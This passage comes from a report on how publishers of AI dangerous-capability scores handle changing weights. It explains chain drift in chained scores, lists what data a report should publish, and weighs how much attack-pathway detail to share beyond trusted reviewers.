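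### Chain drift

A chained score seems to avoid the choice between old and new weights. The publisher starts with model A's score. Whenever a new model arrives, the publisher scores it and the previous model with the current weights and adds the difference to the chained score. Changing the weights does not by itself move the chained score.

The disadvantage is that the chained score depends on the order of events, even when the two models and the two sets of weights are the same. If model B arrives before the patch, the score falls from 0.600 to 0.517. If it arrives after the patch, the score rises to 0.805.

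Errors can also accumulate, a problem economists call chain drift. Suppose model B arrives first and the chained score falls to 0.517. The company speeds up its patching, attackers switch to phishing, and the new weights take effect. The developer then releases model C, which has the same abilities as model A. Under the new weights, C scores 0.205 less than B, so the chained score falls to 0.312. Finally, the company lets its patching lapse and the old weights return.

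Model C is now as capable as A was and the defenses are the same as at the start, so a direct calculation gives 0.600, but the chained score is 0.312. After three such cycles, the chained score would be below zero. Averaging the weights from before and after each release would not help here, because the weights never change at the same moment as the model.

Real models will seldom return to exactly the same abilities, but scores that include a developer's filters can fall and rise again as the developer tightens and loosens them, or as defenses lapse. Statistical offices have had the same problem with supermarket data, where prices drop during a sale and then recover while shoppers change how much they buy. A steady trend in one direction causes much less trouble than repeated falls and rises.

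A publisher can check for drift by regularly scoring the oldest model in the series with the current weights and comparing it directly with the newest. If the direct and chained comparisons differ a lot, readers should rely on the direct one.

### What a report should publish

The four scores for models A and B under the old and new weights are enough to split the total change. Readers need a little more information to split it by ability or to try different weights.

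| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each model's result on each ability, with and without safeguards | Recalculate the score with any weights |
| The old and new weights, with a date and version number | Find out which weights produced which score |
| The old and new models' scores under both sets of weights | Separate the change in capability from the change in weights |
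| The total expected harm behind each set of weights | See whether a weight rose because one route got worse or another got better |
| The reason for each change in a weight | Distinguish real drift from a correction |
| The rules for updating, set in advance | Check whether the publisher followed them |

The third item takes some planning. When a test becomes too easy, its makers replace the tasks as well as the weights, so someone has to run the old model on the new tasks to get a comparable score. Developers should do this before they withdraw the old model from their services. Otherwise the link between the two series of scores is permanently lost, at least for models whose files nobody outside the company has.

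The publisher should leave old scores unchanged after drift, but recalculate them after a correction and keep the originals visible. Martinuz and Ceravolo did something similar when they found errors in how they had reconstructed the history of some flaws. They recalculated the earlier results and reported that the corrections added two flaws and changed parts of the lists, but did not change the main counts.

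Publishing this much could help attackers, who might learn which step of a pathway analysts consider weakest. The workshop's participants favored giving detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies, and broader findings to everyone else. Readers could still redo the split, because they need the weights of broad abilities such as phishing and exploit-finding, but not the probability of each step in an attack. In biology, where even a broad weight might point to a gap in screening, a publisher could give the weights to an independent reviewer, who would publish the two parts of the change.
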